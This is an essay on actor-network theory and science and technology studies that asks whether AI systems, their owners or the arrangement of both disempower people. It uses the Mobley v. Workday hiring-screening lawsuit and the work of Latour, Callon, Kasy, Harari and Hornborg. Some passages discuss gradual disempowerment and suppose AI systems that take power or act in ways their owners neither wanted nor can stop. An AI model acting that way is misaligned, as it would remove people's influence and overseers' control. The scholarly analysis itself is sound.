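# Distributed agency in actor-network theory and science and technology studies: are people disempowered by AI systems, by their owners, or by the arrangement of both?

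## Machines, owners, or the arrangement of both

Actor-network theory (ANT) is an approach to studying society that describes people and things in the same terms, as parts of networks that act together. It developed in the 1980s within science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Its early subjects were laboratories, microbes and a scallop fishery. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people fear that AI systems will take power from humans, and others reply that the power goes to whoever owns the systems. ANT and related work in STS suggest a third answer, that the power lies in arrangements of people, firms, machines and rules rather than in any single part.

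### A hiring case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a US personnel software firm. He got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go forward. Mobley's central allegation is that employers hand over to the software the job of rejecting applicants or moving them on, and that the software does more than apply the employers' own criteria and is, in the court's phrase, "participating in the decision-making process".

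A court at that stage assumes the allegations are true to test whether they would support a claim, so none of this is a finding. Workday denies the allegations, and in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep "full control". Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that the firm has since asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who joined the age-discrimination claim, arguing that the plaintiffs never showed it making hiring decisions for anyone. *Algorithm as Agent*, by the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang (2026), describes a division of control that doesn't fully match either side's account. Employers cannot inspect the software's decision rules or supervise them as they run, but they can cancel the contract, switch off features,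 audit the results and override any single rejection.

Suppose that Mobley's account is right. Who has lost power, and to whom?

According to the machine answer, AI systems themselves take, or come to hold, the power that people lose. On this view, the applicants have lost power to the screening software. The recruiters have too, though less visibly, since they consider only the applicants it lets through.

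According to the owner answer, AI is an instrument, and power goes to those who own or direct it. Recruiters who stop reading files would then be giving up only what their employer chose to give up. Power over applicants would belong to Workday and its customers, who wanted faster hiring and can change or drop the software when it stops suiting them.

The distributed answer is that applicants have lost influence to the whole arrangement, because a rejection depends on all its parts. An employer writes a job posting and pays for a subscription. The applicant creates an account on a web platform and submits a résumé and sometimes a personality test. A model scores the application by rules that the vendor does not disclose, and a recruiter accepts the score. If the recruiter had read the file anyway, the same score might not have led to any rejection. The judge, Rita Lin, put an extreme case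 to Workday's lawyers, in which a vendor deliberately sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing. The vendor would intend the discrimination, but the employers would be the ones refusing to hire, and it appeared to the court that on Workday's reading of the law nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

All three answers concern disempowerment, which is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) uses the word for a loss that could come slowly and without any machine rebelling. People can lose influence even as their welfare rises. Software that matched people to jobs better than recruiters do might leave most applicants better paid but with less say. Discrimination is a separate wrong, because a tool could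 treat every group alike and still take away applicants' chance to argue with someone.

The loss also has to last, so one rejection does not count. Applicants never had much say over whom a firm hires, but they could explain a gap in a résumé to a person, or try another employer in the hope of a different judgment. If that employer runs the same software in the same way, the second judgment may be barely independent of the first. The size of the loss therefore depends on how many employers screen alike, which the lawsuit has not yet established. Boursorama reports that Workday counts more than 11,500 organisations as users, but that figure covers payroll and purchasing as well as personnel, and the firm maintains that most customers never used one of the three screening features in dispute.

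Nothing in the definition settles who gains. Power that applicants lose might pass to a firm, to a machine, or to nobody in particular.

### The machine answer and the owner answer

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the case that machines disempower people in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a World Economic Forum session held in Davos that January. AI, he said, "is not just another tool. It is an agent." A person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or kill someone with it. Harari compared AI to a knife that makes this choice itself, because it can learn, change and decide on its own. If power over an outcome belongs to whoever decides it, then people who hand decisions to such a system also hand over power, and humans as a group lose it. According to The Christian Post, Harari said that humanity's place in the coming world depends on how people value feelings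 and wisdom that they cannot put into words. His view assumes that the system's choices are its own in some sense in which a thermostat's are not, a premise that the knife comparison illustrates but cannot establish. The machine need not be malicious or conscious, or escape anyone's control, since people can give decisions away one at a time.

The economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues for the owner answer in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, starting from how people build these systems. An AI system optimises for an objective that somebody has to choose. The choice belongs to those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build and run the system, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. Conflicts over AI are therefore between groups of people. Oxford's Department of Economics, presenting Kasy's 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*,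 puts those who control the machines on one side and everyone else on the other. David Autor (2026), an MIT economist who reviewed the book, called this reframing "almost self-evidently correct" and restated it as a question of whose values AI will pursue and who decides. Kasy can grant that the machine does something intricate between receiving its objective and producing a result, but he denies that this makes the machine a party to the conflict.

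These two views differ on whether a system keeps the objective its owner gave it. As long as a system does what its owner wanted, the decisions it makes "by itself" are the owner's decisions, carried out faster and more often. If it does something its owner neither wanted nor can stop, ownership no longer explains the outcome. The Workday case fits neither view well. Nobody in it claims that the software has its own aims, but it is also hard to say which owner directs the decision. Workday built the software and points to its customers, who, if Chang is right, cannot read the rules by which it rejects people.

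### Where actor-network theory came from

STS researchers argued over a similar pair of views long before anyone applied them to hiring software. Lezaun (2017) recounts in *Actor-Network Theory* that in the late 1970s a number of researchers began to study science by watching scientists at work, particularly during controversies. In an early example, *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar followed the making of facts at the Salk Institute in California. The book's subtitle was "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts", but they removed the word "social" for the second edition in 1986 because they had come to think that a word which applied to everything in the laboratory was no longer informative.

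Latour, Michel Callon, John Law and a few others developed ANT out of this work during the 1980s. It was based at an engineering school in Paris, at some distance from the city's academic sociologists. The essay *Networks*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, starts from a 1981 paper, "Unscrewing the Big Leviathan", in which Callon and Latour complained that sociologists change their framework whenever they move from a small actor to a large one. They wanted a single vocabulary for both, and for things as well as people, and they borrowed much of it.

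Actor-network theorists took the term actant from the semiotics of A. J. Greimas, a theory of how meaning works in texts and stories. In a story, a storm or a stolen ring can drive the plot as well as a hero can, and an actant in ANT is likewise anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. They took the term translation from the philosopher Michel Serres, and use it for the process by which one actant redefines the goals of others and comes to speak or act for them. Serres had drawn on information theory, and he held that a message always changes somewhat between sender and receiver. Callon's 1986 study of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany used the borrowed terms. A few marine biologists wanted to introduce scallop harvesting there. In Callon's account, they had to win over their sceptical colleagues and the fishermen, as well as the scallop larvae, the currents and the parasites,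 until they could speak for all of them. A hiring system can be described the same way. An employer wants a good colleague, and the software turns this wish into a score for how well a résumé fits a posting. The score then speaks for the employer in this sense, though it no longer matches exactly what the employer wanted.

ANT scholars rejected two familiar ways of explaining such things. Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. The opposite view holds that society, with its classes and interests, is the real cause and simply uses technology. ANT scholars argued that both views take a finished "technology" or a finished "society" for granted, when the two have formed together as people and things built networks. Their rule of symmetry is therefore to describe humans and nonhumans in one vocabulary, without deciding beforehand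 which of them acts. Callon and Latour bluntly stated their break with fellow sociologists: "We have never been interested in giving a social explanation of anything".

Some of those sociologists thought that ANT had avoided one error by making the other. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected that an account of what scallops or microbes do must rely on reports from scientists, usually those who won the argument, and that ANT was therefore moving back towards accepting scientists' and engineers' own accounts of their work. The objection applies with some force to AI, because anyone outside Workday who wants to describe what its software does to a job application has to rely heavily on information from Workday.

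The answer that machines disempower people resembles technological determinism, and the answer that owners do resembles the view that society simply uses technology. Harari and Kasy do not fit these positions exactly, because each accepts some of what the other side says. The World Economic Forum billed Harari's session with a question about the choices people must make today, which would be pointless if those choices could not affect the course of technology. Kasy rejects the idea that the advance of AI is inevitable, but the owners he describes get their power from computers and energy as well as from other people.

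### The distributed answer, strong and weak

The strong form of the distributed answer is that asking whether machines or owners hold the power is a badly posed question, because power arises only when the parts are connected and no part has a share of it beforehand. Asking how much belongs to each is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length and how much from its width. *Networks* gives the example of a drug molecule, whose properties differ between a laboratory sample, a tablet and a patient's body, so it has no fixed set of properties. Likewise, Workday's model rejects nobody unless it has postings to match and an employer who acts on its scores, and Workday has no more influence over applicants than any other software firm unless it has a model that employers trust.

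In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, a recent STS paper, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) go much of the way towards this position. They describe AI as a project in which financiers and large companies bind chips, data centres, loans, labour and public attention into one network. They call debates about what AI really is a "decoy", because these fix critics' attention on technical detail while the network keeps growing. Anyone who wants to hold the project to account, they argue, should target this building of networks and markets, not single firms or product specifications. This argument rejects the claim that machines disempower people, but does much less to undermine the claim that owners do. Vertesi and colleagues write throughout of an elite that gains wealth and power from the network, and Kasy could accept most of those passages as they stand. To hold the strong form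 consistently, one would have to stop naming the winners this way or explain how an elite can win power that no part of the network holds.

The weak form is only the claim that both answers leave out part of the cause. The machine answer leaves out the contract that put the software between applicant and recruiter, and the owner answer leaves out how little the employer, who formally directs the hiring, knows about the rules that reject applicants. One part can still matter far more than the rest, and Workday and its customers can still take nearly all the benefit.

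The weak form risks being trivial, because every event has many causes and listing more of them doesn't provide an alternative to Kasy's account. It is worth holding only if what it adds changes a conclusion, such as what would give applicants their influence back. The secrecy of the decision rules could plausibly do this. If Workday had to publish the rules, applicants might gain something to contest even though the owner and the software stayed the same.

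ANT's founders built it to describe particular cases, not to settle general questions like this one, and they were modest, even rude, about it as a theory. In a 1997 lecture, Latour found fault with all three words in the theory's name, and with the hyphen as well. The geographer Andrew Barry, whom Lezaun quotes, calls it a set of "pieces of theoretical equipment" to try out, modify or abandon, "but never simply applied". After the early studies of scallops and microbes, its users went on to study markets and France's highest administrative court. Perhaps the nearest this older work comes to AI is Fabian Muniesa's study of the Paris stock exchange, where an algorithm combined prices differently in the last minutes of trading. Such studies show in detail how an arrangement came to hold together, but they don't forecast arrangements that nobody has built yet. Critics of early ANT also often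 complained of its neglect of value judgments. Anyone who uses ANT to study structural risk, meaning harm that comes from the arrangement of incentives and institutions rather than from any one accident or misuse, will therefore need other sources for the forecasts and for much of the standard of harm.

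## What it means to say that a thing acts

The distributed answer attributes power to an arrangement of machines, rules, people and firms. This makes sense only if a thing can do something rather than only be used. Most people would agree that a hiring model affects applicants, but fewer would say that it acts. Much of the dispute over actor-network theory is about whether acting differs from having an effect.

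### Actants and programmes of action

Latour used the word "actant" for anything that makes a difference to what happens, preferring it to "agent" because English speakers seldom call a nonhuman thing an agent. An actant contributes to a "programme of action", the series of goals, steps and intentions that someone could recount in a story. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) gives an example. Latour, in a bad mood one morning, decided to drive without his seat belt. A red light flashed, then an alarm sounded, and after twenty seconds he put the belt on. The programme was that if a car is moving, its driver wears a belt, and that morning the alarm, the law and Latour each carried out part of it. He then had his garage disconnect the sensor, so the programme failed in his car. Engineers responded with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes.

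Under the rule of symmetry, a researcher describes the driver and the alarm in the same vocabulary. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) defines symmetry by what stays constant through a series of changes. In the seat-belt story, the task of getting the driver strapped in stays constant while it moves from the driver's conscience to an alarm and then to an automatic belt. Latour does not want to start with finished human subjects and finished objects, though he allows that he may end up with them. Symmetry is therefore a rule about where a description starts. A researcher can follow it without believing that drivers and alarms are alike, although some of Latour's sentences can suggest that they are.

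### The gunman and the gun

Latour's best-known example comes from the American argument over gun control. Campaigners for stricter limits on gun sales say that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun owners, replies that people kill people. Latour calls the campaigners' position materialist, because on this view the gun acts through its physical parts and turns a law-abiding citizen into a criminal. He calls the NRA's position sociological, because on this view the gun is a neutral carrier of its owner's will and only adds efficiency to a killing that would have happened anyway.

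Latour admits that he has caricatured both sides. The campaigners' serious claim is that people's characters and abilities depend partly on what they are holding, and no campaigner thinks that a gun kills by itself. The NRA has to concede that the gun adds something, if only speed. Latour thinks both sides still make the same mistake of assuming that the person or the gun has a fixed nature before the two come together.

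In Latour's story, an angry man wants revenge but is not strong enough to get it, so he picks up a gun. He may do exactly what he set out to do, in which case the gun was a tool and the NRA is right. He may instead do what the gun is for, so that its design has replaced his purpose, as the materialist says. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common. The man only wanted to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. Neither the man nor the gun had this goal beforehand, and Latour attributes the act to a new actor, a "citizen-gun" or "gun-citizen". The gun has also changed, from a sporting gun into a weapon pointed at someone who is screaming.

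Latour describes two symmetrical myths about technology. In one, it is a neutral tool under complete human control, and in the other, it is autonomous and no human can master it. Each myth attributes all the action to either the person or the technology and treats the other as a mere go-between. Kasy's account of AI as a means to its owners' objectives resembles the NRA's slogan, though it is more careful. Harari's knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder is an example of the opposite myth. Something like Latour's third outcome is easy to imagine in hiring. A recruiter who set out to find a good colleague may, when given a ranked list of two thousand names, come to want mainly to cut the list to ten.

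The gun example is weaker than its fame suggests, however. Latour offers no evidence that the third outcome is the common one. Testing that would require comparing quarrels in which a gun was at hand with similar quarrels in which there was none. Even if he is right, the new goal still belongs to the man, although the gun led him to adopt it. Someone who believes that only people act can accept the whole story and explain it by saying that people are easily influenced. The example does count against the assumption that a tool leaves its user's purposes unchanged. The NRA's position depends on that assumption, and so does the argument that AI cannot matter in itself because it is only an instrument.

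Latour also points out that the parties can easily be described at a larger or smaller scale. He could replace the gunman with a class of unemployed loiterers, or with the man's unconscious motives. He could describe the gun as a trigger, a spring and a firing pin, or as what the gun lobby puts in the hands of children, in which case the actant is a commercial network. A writer who calls the object "a gun" rather than "the gun industry" has therefore partly decided whether owners appear in the account, as has one who writes "the algorithm" rather than "Workday".

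### Interference, composition, black-boxing and delegation

Latour calls what the gun does "mediation", a general term he uses in four senses. The gun illustrates one of them, interference, in which joining with a thing changes the goal.

Composition concerns who performs an action. A chimpanzee that cannot reach a banana picks up a stick, finds it too blunt, sharpens it and then gets the banana. Latour insists on a plural verb here, so that the chimp plus the sharp stick "reach" the banana. He objects to headlines such as "Man flies" for the same reason. Flying takes airports, launch pads and ticket counters as well as planes and pilots, so he writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies". He doesn't mind if people name a prime mover, as long as they still count everything else the action needs. But composition only lists what an action needs, without showing how much each item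 matters. It includes ticket counters alongside wings, although a plane can take off without a ticket counter.

Black-boxing hides this joint work. While an overhead projector works, people at a lecture look at the screen and don't notice the projector. When it breaks down, they notice an object, then a collection of lenses and bulbs, and then a group of repairmen going through a practised routine. Latour sets out seven steps by which unrelated parts become a single unit that nobody notices, and a breakdown moves the unit back through those steps. He invites readers to look round the room and ask how many people would appear if each thing in it broke. On this view, the number of actants isn't fixed, since the projector can count as none, one or a hundred depending on whether and how it breaks down.

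Some networks are treated as a single thing only briefly. *After the individual in society* (Callon and Law, 1997) describes an electric car that the French electricity company EDF promoted in the early 1970s. At different times the project involved fuel cells, platinum electrodes, town councils, ministries and car manufacturers. If they had all kept working together, a customer could have walked into a showroom and asked for the two-door version without thinking about any of them. By Callon and Law's account, the arrangement began to break down after a few weeks. Similarly, an applicant screened by hiring software normally sees only a rejection, but Mobley's lawsuit exposed the vendor, the subscription and the scoring rules behind it.

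Delegation moves a task into another material, and Latour considers it the most important of the four. In his example, a university wants drivers to slow down on campus, so its engineers install a speed bump. Drivers who once had to think of the students' safety now slow down to protect their suspension. The bump keeps slowing cars after the engineers have left. Latour therefore denies that it is just matter and writes that it is "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers".

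The change has drawbacks that the chancellor cannot see. A driver can plead with a policeman, and a policeman can wave an ambulance through, but a speed bump allows neither. A driver who slows down to protect his suspension has learned nothing about students, and will presumably speed up where the bumps end.

### The door-closer and its script

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* Latour developed the idea of delegation using an even more ordinary object, an automatic door-closer, also called a groom. One freezing February day there was a handwritten note on a door at La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris, saying that the groom was on strike and asking people, for God's sake, to keep the door closed.

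Latour proposes finding out what such a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do if it were not there. Without hinges, visitors would have to knock a hole in the wall and repair the wall behind them. Without a door-closer, the building needs either many well-trained visitors or a porter. A porter costs money and may still fail after two months of reliable work.

The test works on hiring software too. Without it, rejecting Mobley in the middle of the night would have required a recruiter working at that hour, and few employers would pay for one. If Mobley is right, the software did more than replace a recruiter's work, because it produced a kind of rejection that would hardly have existed otherwise. But the test sets a low bar. A tree fallen across a road also passes, since without the tree somebody would have to put up a barrier to stop the traffic.

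A cheap door-closer has a strong spring that slams the door. People who work in the building learn to go through quickly and well apart, while visitors who crowd through get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on people "prescription", a word he borrowed from his colleague Madeleine Akrich, whose better-known term is "script". Designers build objects around assumptions about who will use them and how, so an object assigns parts to its users much as a film script assigns parts to actors. Users can refuse the part, as Latour did when he had his garage disconnect the seat-belt sensor. A script is therefore much better evidence of what the designers expected than of what people do.

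Latour writes that nonhumans "take over the selective attitudes of those who engineered them", and he calls the effect on visitors discrimination. "Attitudes" seems too strong for a spring. The engineers need not have had anything against visitors and may simply have pictured a user who already knew the door. Perhaps the example's most useful lesson for thinking about screening software is that a device can sort people in a way that neither its maker nor its owner chose.

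### Where the strategy is

Callon and Law extend the argument about doors to directors. They begin with the primatologist Shirley Strum's work on baboons in Kenya. A baboon can lead only with its body, and has to be present to keep its authority. Human leaders also have walls, letters and secret police, and Callon and Law ask what a leader would be without them.

Callon and Law give the example of Andrew, the director of a large British laboratory, who worries that an important project will fall behind. He knows this because scientists fill in time slips, which administrators check and code into the figures that reach his desk. Callon and Law then imagine taking away his telephone, his fax machine, his secretary, the trains and planes, and the deference of his staff. They conclude that Andrew would no longer be a strategist, because his capacity for strategy is an effect of the whole arrangement,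 as power is in other ANT work. They call such an arrangement a "hybrid collectif", a pattern of relations between people and things that carries out an action and changes it along the way.

This claim is bolder than the one about the speed bump, which says that things make a difference but leaves intention in people, where most suppose it to be. Callon and Law relocate intention, as does Latour, who writes in the gun chapter that intentionality is a property of institutions, not of objects or humans. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) says that people acquire subjectivity and intentionality by connecting to something that circulates, much as a household subscribes to cable television.

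Andrew's story does not establish this. It shows that he needs the fax machine and the time slips, but he also needs oxygen, and we don't attribute his strategy to the oxygen. In the thought experiment he mostly loses the means of finding out what is happening and of getting others to respond. He could still want the project finished on time. Callon and Law do not consider the opposite case, which would tell us more, where Andrew leaves but the office, the figures and the staff stay. If any competent successor would see the same numbers and make the same decision, the strategy does look like a feature of the arrangement, but if the laboratory would lose direction, a good part of the strategy was Andrew's.

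Callon and Law also retell the political theorist Langdon Winner's story about the New York planner Robert Moses, who supposedly built the bridges over a parkway to Long Island too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. They use it to argue that the material matters, since a billboard announcing the ban might not have worked. They add that a billboard with enough policing might have worked, and that special low buses might have fit under the bridges. But the story is doubtful. The sociologist Bernward Joerges argued in 1999 that the rules already kept buses off the parkways. If so, the story credits the bridges with what a regulation did, and Latour's test of imagining the object absent would have revealed this only to someone who knew the traffic rules.

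### Agency without intention

In *Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (2014), the sociologist Edwin Sayes tries to sort out what ANT scholars mean when they say that nonhumans have agency. Latour recommended the article on his own website and called it "very balanced" (*A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, 2014), so it is about as close to an agreed reading as the subject has.

Sayes finds several senses in which a thing can be said to act, which David Banks sets out in a review for The Society Pages. Things can make human society possible by giving relationships a lasting form. Banks gives the example of a hiking trail, which spares a park official from standing there to point the way. Things can also be mediators, which add something of their own and may upset people's plans. Callon and Law give a good example in the TSR2, a British warplane of the 1950s. The planners hoped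 that it could take off vertically from forest clearings, but engineers found that such an aircraft would be huge, use a lot of fuel and have a short range, so the aircraft changed the requirement.

In another of Sayes's senses, things belong to moral and political associations. The seat belt has no morals, but whether Latour obeys the law depends on it as well as on his reasoning, his upbringing and his fear of a fine. Finally, things gather the actions of people from distant times and places. Banks notes that Moses still disrupts New Yorkers' commutes long after his death.

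None of these senses requires intention. Sayes separates agency from intention, subjectivity and free will. What he calls a minimal conception of agency covers every entity that makes a difference to another entity or to a network. He excludes purely symbolic entities, supernatural entities, and things large enough to contain both humans and nonhumans from the term "nonhuman". On this usage, Workday's scoring model is a nonhuman, while Workday the company is an actant but not a nonhuman, because it is partly made of people.

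Philosophers usually mean something different by an agent. In Donald Davidson's influential account, something a person does is an action if, under at least one description, the person did it intentionally and for a reason. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Alerting the prowler was also his action, because he did it with the same movement that turned on the light, which he did on purpose. A speed bump slows cars, but under no description does it do so for a reason of its own. Springs and concrete are not agents in Davidson's sense, whether or not AI systems that plan are, and on Sayes's reading no ANT scholar needs them to be.

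ANT scholars cause confusion when they apply philosophers' terms to things that meet only the minimal standard. Latour writes that a gun can have goals, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say". The engineers' word is better, because a gun's function is what its makers designed it to do, whereas "goal" suggests that the gun wants to kill. Latour also writes that the various actants must share responsibility for the killing, although Sayes, answering Banks, agreed that ANT gives no way to ask which people should be held accountable.

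### Who can report what a thing does

Collins and Yearley (1992) named their attack, *Epistemological chicken*, after the game of running across a road in front of traffic, in which the last to cross wins. They thought that sociologists of science had been playing a similar game for years, with each school doubting more than the one before, and that giving agency to things was the latest example.

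Collins and Yearley objected to how actor-network theory uses expert reports. Sociologists who studied only what biologists believed about Callon's scallops could treat those beliefs as something to explain. Once the scallops' behaviour becomes part of the explanation, sociologists must either become scallop experts themselves or repeat what the experts tell them. The two also argued that, without the unusual vocabulary, the result reads much like conventional history of science.

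Callon and Latour replied in the same volume. They rejected the division of labour behind the objection, in which natural scientists have authority over things and sociologists over people. They argued that this division takes for granted a boundary between the natural and the social that scientists and engineers are still drawing as they work. In his lecture, Latour adds that ANT is a method, not a theory, "a very crude method to learn from the actors" without deciding beforehand what they are capable of.

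This reply works best while scientists still disagree, because a researcher can then report several rival accounts of the scallops without choosing between them. It works less well once scientists have settled on one account, and the lecture makes this difficulty clearer. Biologists and fishermen can tell a researcher what they do and why, but scallop larvae cannot, so the researcher has to learn about them from a biologist.

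Collins and Yearley were right, then, but more about evidence than about agency. Anyone can watch a door slam, but hiring software is more like the scallops, which outsiders need experts to interpret, and the people who know the software best are defending a lawsuit. Outsiders can still check some things without relying on the vendor's interpretation. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores. This would not reveal the software's rules, but it would show a difference that the software makes.

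In her 1990 review of Latour's *Science in Action*, "Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!", Olga Amsterdamska objected that his talk of allies and alliances blurs the difference between humans and things, and between one way of winning support and another. If persuading a colleague and getting an instrument to work both count as enlisting an ally, it becomes hard to ask whether a scientist won an argument through evidence or through pressure.

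In the gun chapter, Latour answers that he does not want to throw everything "into the same pot", only to draw the distinctions along different lines. In the lecture he boasts of the "ridiculous poverty" of ANT's vocabulary, which he says is deliberate, so that it cannot replace the richer words of the people under study. On this defence, the difference between persuasion and pressure should come back into the account through what those people say, if the researcher asks them. But the method's own terms do not prompt the researcher to ask, and people who have yielded to pressure are not always keen to talk about it.

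### Consequences without agency

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg accepts that things matter but thinks it is a mistake to say that they act. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, Hornborg (2017) argues that researchers can expose exploitative power relations only if they distinguish subjects from objects. He is concerned about fetishism, the habit of crediting an object with powers that come from relations between people. Marx had said this of commodities, and Hornborg extends it to technology. In *Alf Hornborg on Technology as Fetish*, he argues that people attribute a machine's power to its own properties and its inventors' ingenuity, and so lose sight of the social relations of exchange. A machine runs only as long as somebody can buy the fuel, metal and labour for it on terms that make it worth running, and saying that the machine acts leaves out any unfairness in those terms.

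In a Spanish translation of a 2021 essay, Hornborg (2026) writes that most defenders of "object agency" want to fight distinctions that support Euro-American domination. He does not object to that aim, but he thinks they have chosen the wrong target. In *The Political Economy of Technofetishism*, Hornborg (2015) compares modern technology with the animism of native Amazonia, where people who attribute agency to artifacts often treat them as persons too. He wants anthropologists to ask how power relations come to look natural in both settings, and he thinks they need the categories of subject and object to do so.

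Latour had already answered critics of this kind in *Pandora's Hope*. He says that people who want to restore the human labour hidden behind machines are repeating the NRA's claim that only humans act. He replies, "A fine story, but it comes centuries too late," because humans have delegated so much to things that no recognisable human world would remain without them.

Hornborg claims that talk of machines' agency distracts attention from who pays for them, not that machines add nothing, so the comparison with the NRA misses his argument. Latour's own examples give Hornborg some support. In the exercise with the objects in a room, Latour asks which forest the wood came from and which quarry supplied the stone, but never what anyone paid for either. Banks reports a similar complaint by the anthropologist Kim Fortun, who said in 2013 that Latour's work has very little about toxic chemicals,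 corporate wrongdoing or war. Still, Latour's method does not rule out including prices. Someone who follows a hiring model back through its suppliers can record the wages and contracts along the way, and Vertesi and colleagues do something close to this for AI as a whole.

Part of the dispute is over the word "agency". Hornborg grants that artifacts have consequences, which is all that Sayes's minimal agency requires. If ANT scholars claimed nothing more, the two sides would differ only in wording. Some also claim that tools change their users' purposes, which Hornborg has no need to deny and which researchers can check case by case. Sayes admits that ANT cannot give a general account of how such effects vary across times and places, so finding that a model changed what one employer's recruiters wanted would not show what happens at the next. These scholars also claim that purpose belongs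 to the arrangement rather than to anyone in it, but neither the example of the gun nor that of Andrew's fax machine gives a good reason to believe this.

Hornborg's distinction between sentient and non-sentient things, which he defends in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, is also still needed to say who is worse off. A job applicant can lose a say in the decisions that shape his life, but a scoring model, as far as anyone knows, loses nothing when an employer switches it off. Explaining why an applicant was rejected doesn't require the distinction, and there it does no harm to describe the applicant, the recruiter and the model in the same words.

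## How actor-network theory explains power

Latour (1986) argued in *The power of associations* that power results from people's obedience and so cannot explain it. Andrew, the laboratory director who could not lead without his fax machine and his administrators, has power over his scientists in the ordinary sense. They fill in time slips because someone acting for him tells them to, and most people would say that they comply because he has power. On Latour's account, he has power only because the scientists and everyone else do what he asks.

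### Orders that other people carry out

Latour began with the paradox that people who have power but do not use it make nothing happen, and when they do use it, others perform the action. His example was Amin Gemayel, then president of Lebanon, who officially ruled the country although few people carried out his orders. He concluded that power is "not something you may possess and hoard" (quoted in Mills 2018, *What has become of critique?*, a critical survey of Latour's sociology). Latour accepted the word "power" as a summary of what many people have done together, but objected to using it to explain why they did it.

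Latour contrasted two models of how an order travels. In the diffusion model, a powerful person gives the order its force, and it keeps moving unless something stops it. Only failure then needs explaining, usually by the ignorance or ill will of whoever got in the way. In the translation model, an order has no force of its own and depends on what each recipient does with it. Recipients can pass it on, change it, use it for their own purposes or forget it, and their reasons may have little to do with the sender's. It is therefore surprising when an order reaches the end of a long chain unchanged.

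Suppose a head of personnel tells three recruiters to interview only graduates. One obeys because the rule shortens her pile of applications, and another because he wants a promotion. The third quietly interviews anyone who impresses her. Only the third recruiter's behavior needs explaining on the diffusion model, but all three recruiters' behavior does on the translation model. The first might well stop obeying in a slow month, when she has time to read every application.

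Screening software changes this chain because it does not decide on its own to bend the rule for a promising applicant. The head of personnel needs the cooperation of fewer people inside the firm, although she now needs a vendor and its engineers. So the translation model gives a reason to think that automation affects power: it changes how many people can decline to pass an order on.

Latour's reversal works best against a circular explanation, in which obedience is the only evidence for the power that supposedly causes it. It does not show that power never causes anything, because the effect of one event can cause the next. A general who spent last year winning over an army can use it this year to make a town surrender. Latour could answer that the townspeople surrender to soldiers and guns rather than to "power", and that the general depends on the soldiers obeying him again each day.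 This is sound advice about explanation. Mills, who rejects much else in Latour, accepts it and wants sociologists to treat power as a starting point for finding out which mechanisms are at work. But the general still has a large advantage over the town, even if sociologists don't explain it as "power".

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon's study of scallop fishing follows an attempt to assemble power, from its beginning to its collapse. During the 1970s, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest. The stock in St Brieuc Bay was also declining, but more slowly. Scallops there lose their roe in spring and summer, and customers prefer scallops with roe, so the fishermen stayed ashore for half the year.

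Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) starts with a conference at Brest in 1972, where three marine researchers reported on a trip to Japan. Growers there put collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae "anchored" themselves to the collectors, out of reach of predators, and the growers later sowed the young scallops on the seabed. The researchers wanted to know whether this would work in France, where the species was different and nobody had studied its early life.

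Callon divides what they did next into four "moments", which can overlap. In the first, problematisation, someone defines a problem so as to become indispensable to solving it. The researchers asked whether the local scallop species anchors. Their reports described the fishermen as greedy but aware of their long-term interests, their scientific colleagues as knowing nothing about scallops but wishing to learn, and the scallops as "wanting" to survive. None of them could reach these goals alone, and by the researchers' account each needed the question about anchoring answered. Callon calls this question an obligatory passage point, a place in a network that others must go through to reach their goals, though at this stage it existed only on paper.

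Interessement, which Callon takes from the Latin for being in between, means putting something between possible allies and whoever else might claim them. For the larvae, the researchers used lines of fine-meshed bags, which kept starfish out and protected the larvae from currents and dredges. For the fishermen, they used meetings and graphs of the falling stock, aimed at the fishermen's representatives rather than the whole fleet. They reached their colleagues through conferences and publications.

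If this succeeds, the others accept the roles laid out for them, a step Callon calls enrolment. He describes it as a negotiation, even with the scallops. The larvae anchored better where the tidal currents were weak, and let go when lines moved or rubbed together. They grew more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, which stopped the water circulating, so the researchers had to change materials. The number of larvae never reached Japanese levels, but the other scientists accepted that the species anchored, on condition that the researchers credit earlier work that had predicted it. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

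In mobilisation, a few come to stand for many. Callon writes that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak". About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, some delegates represented the fishermen, and the colleagues who attended conferences represented their whole field. Callon compares counting anchored larvae to counting votes. The researchers turned the larvae into numbers and then into curves, which they could take to a room in Brest. There, in November 1974, three men spoke for the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists.

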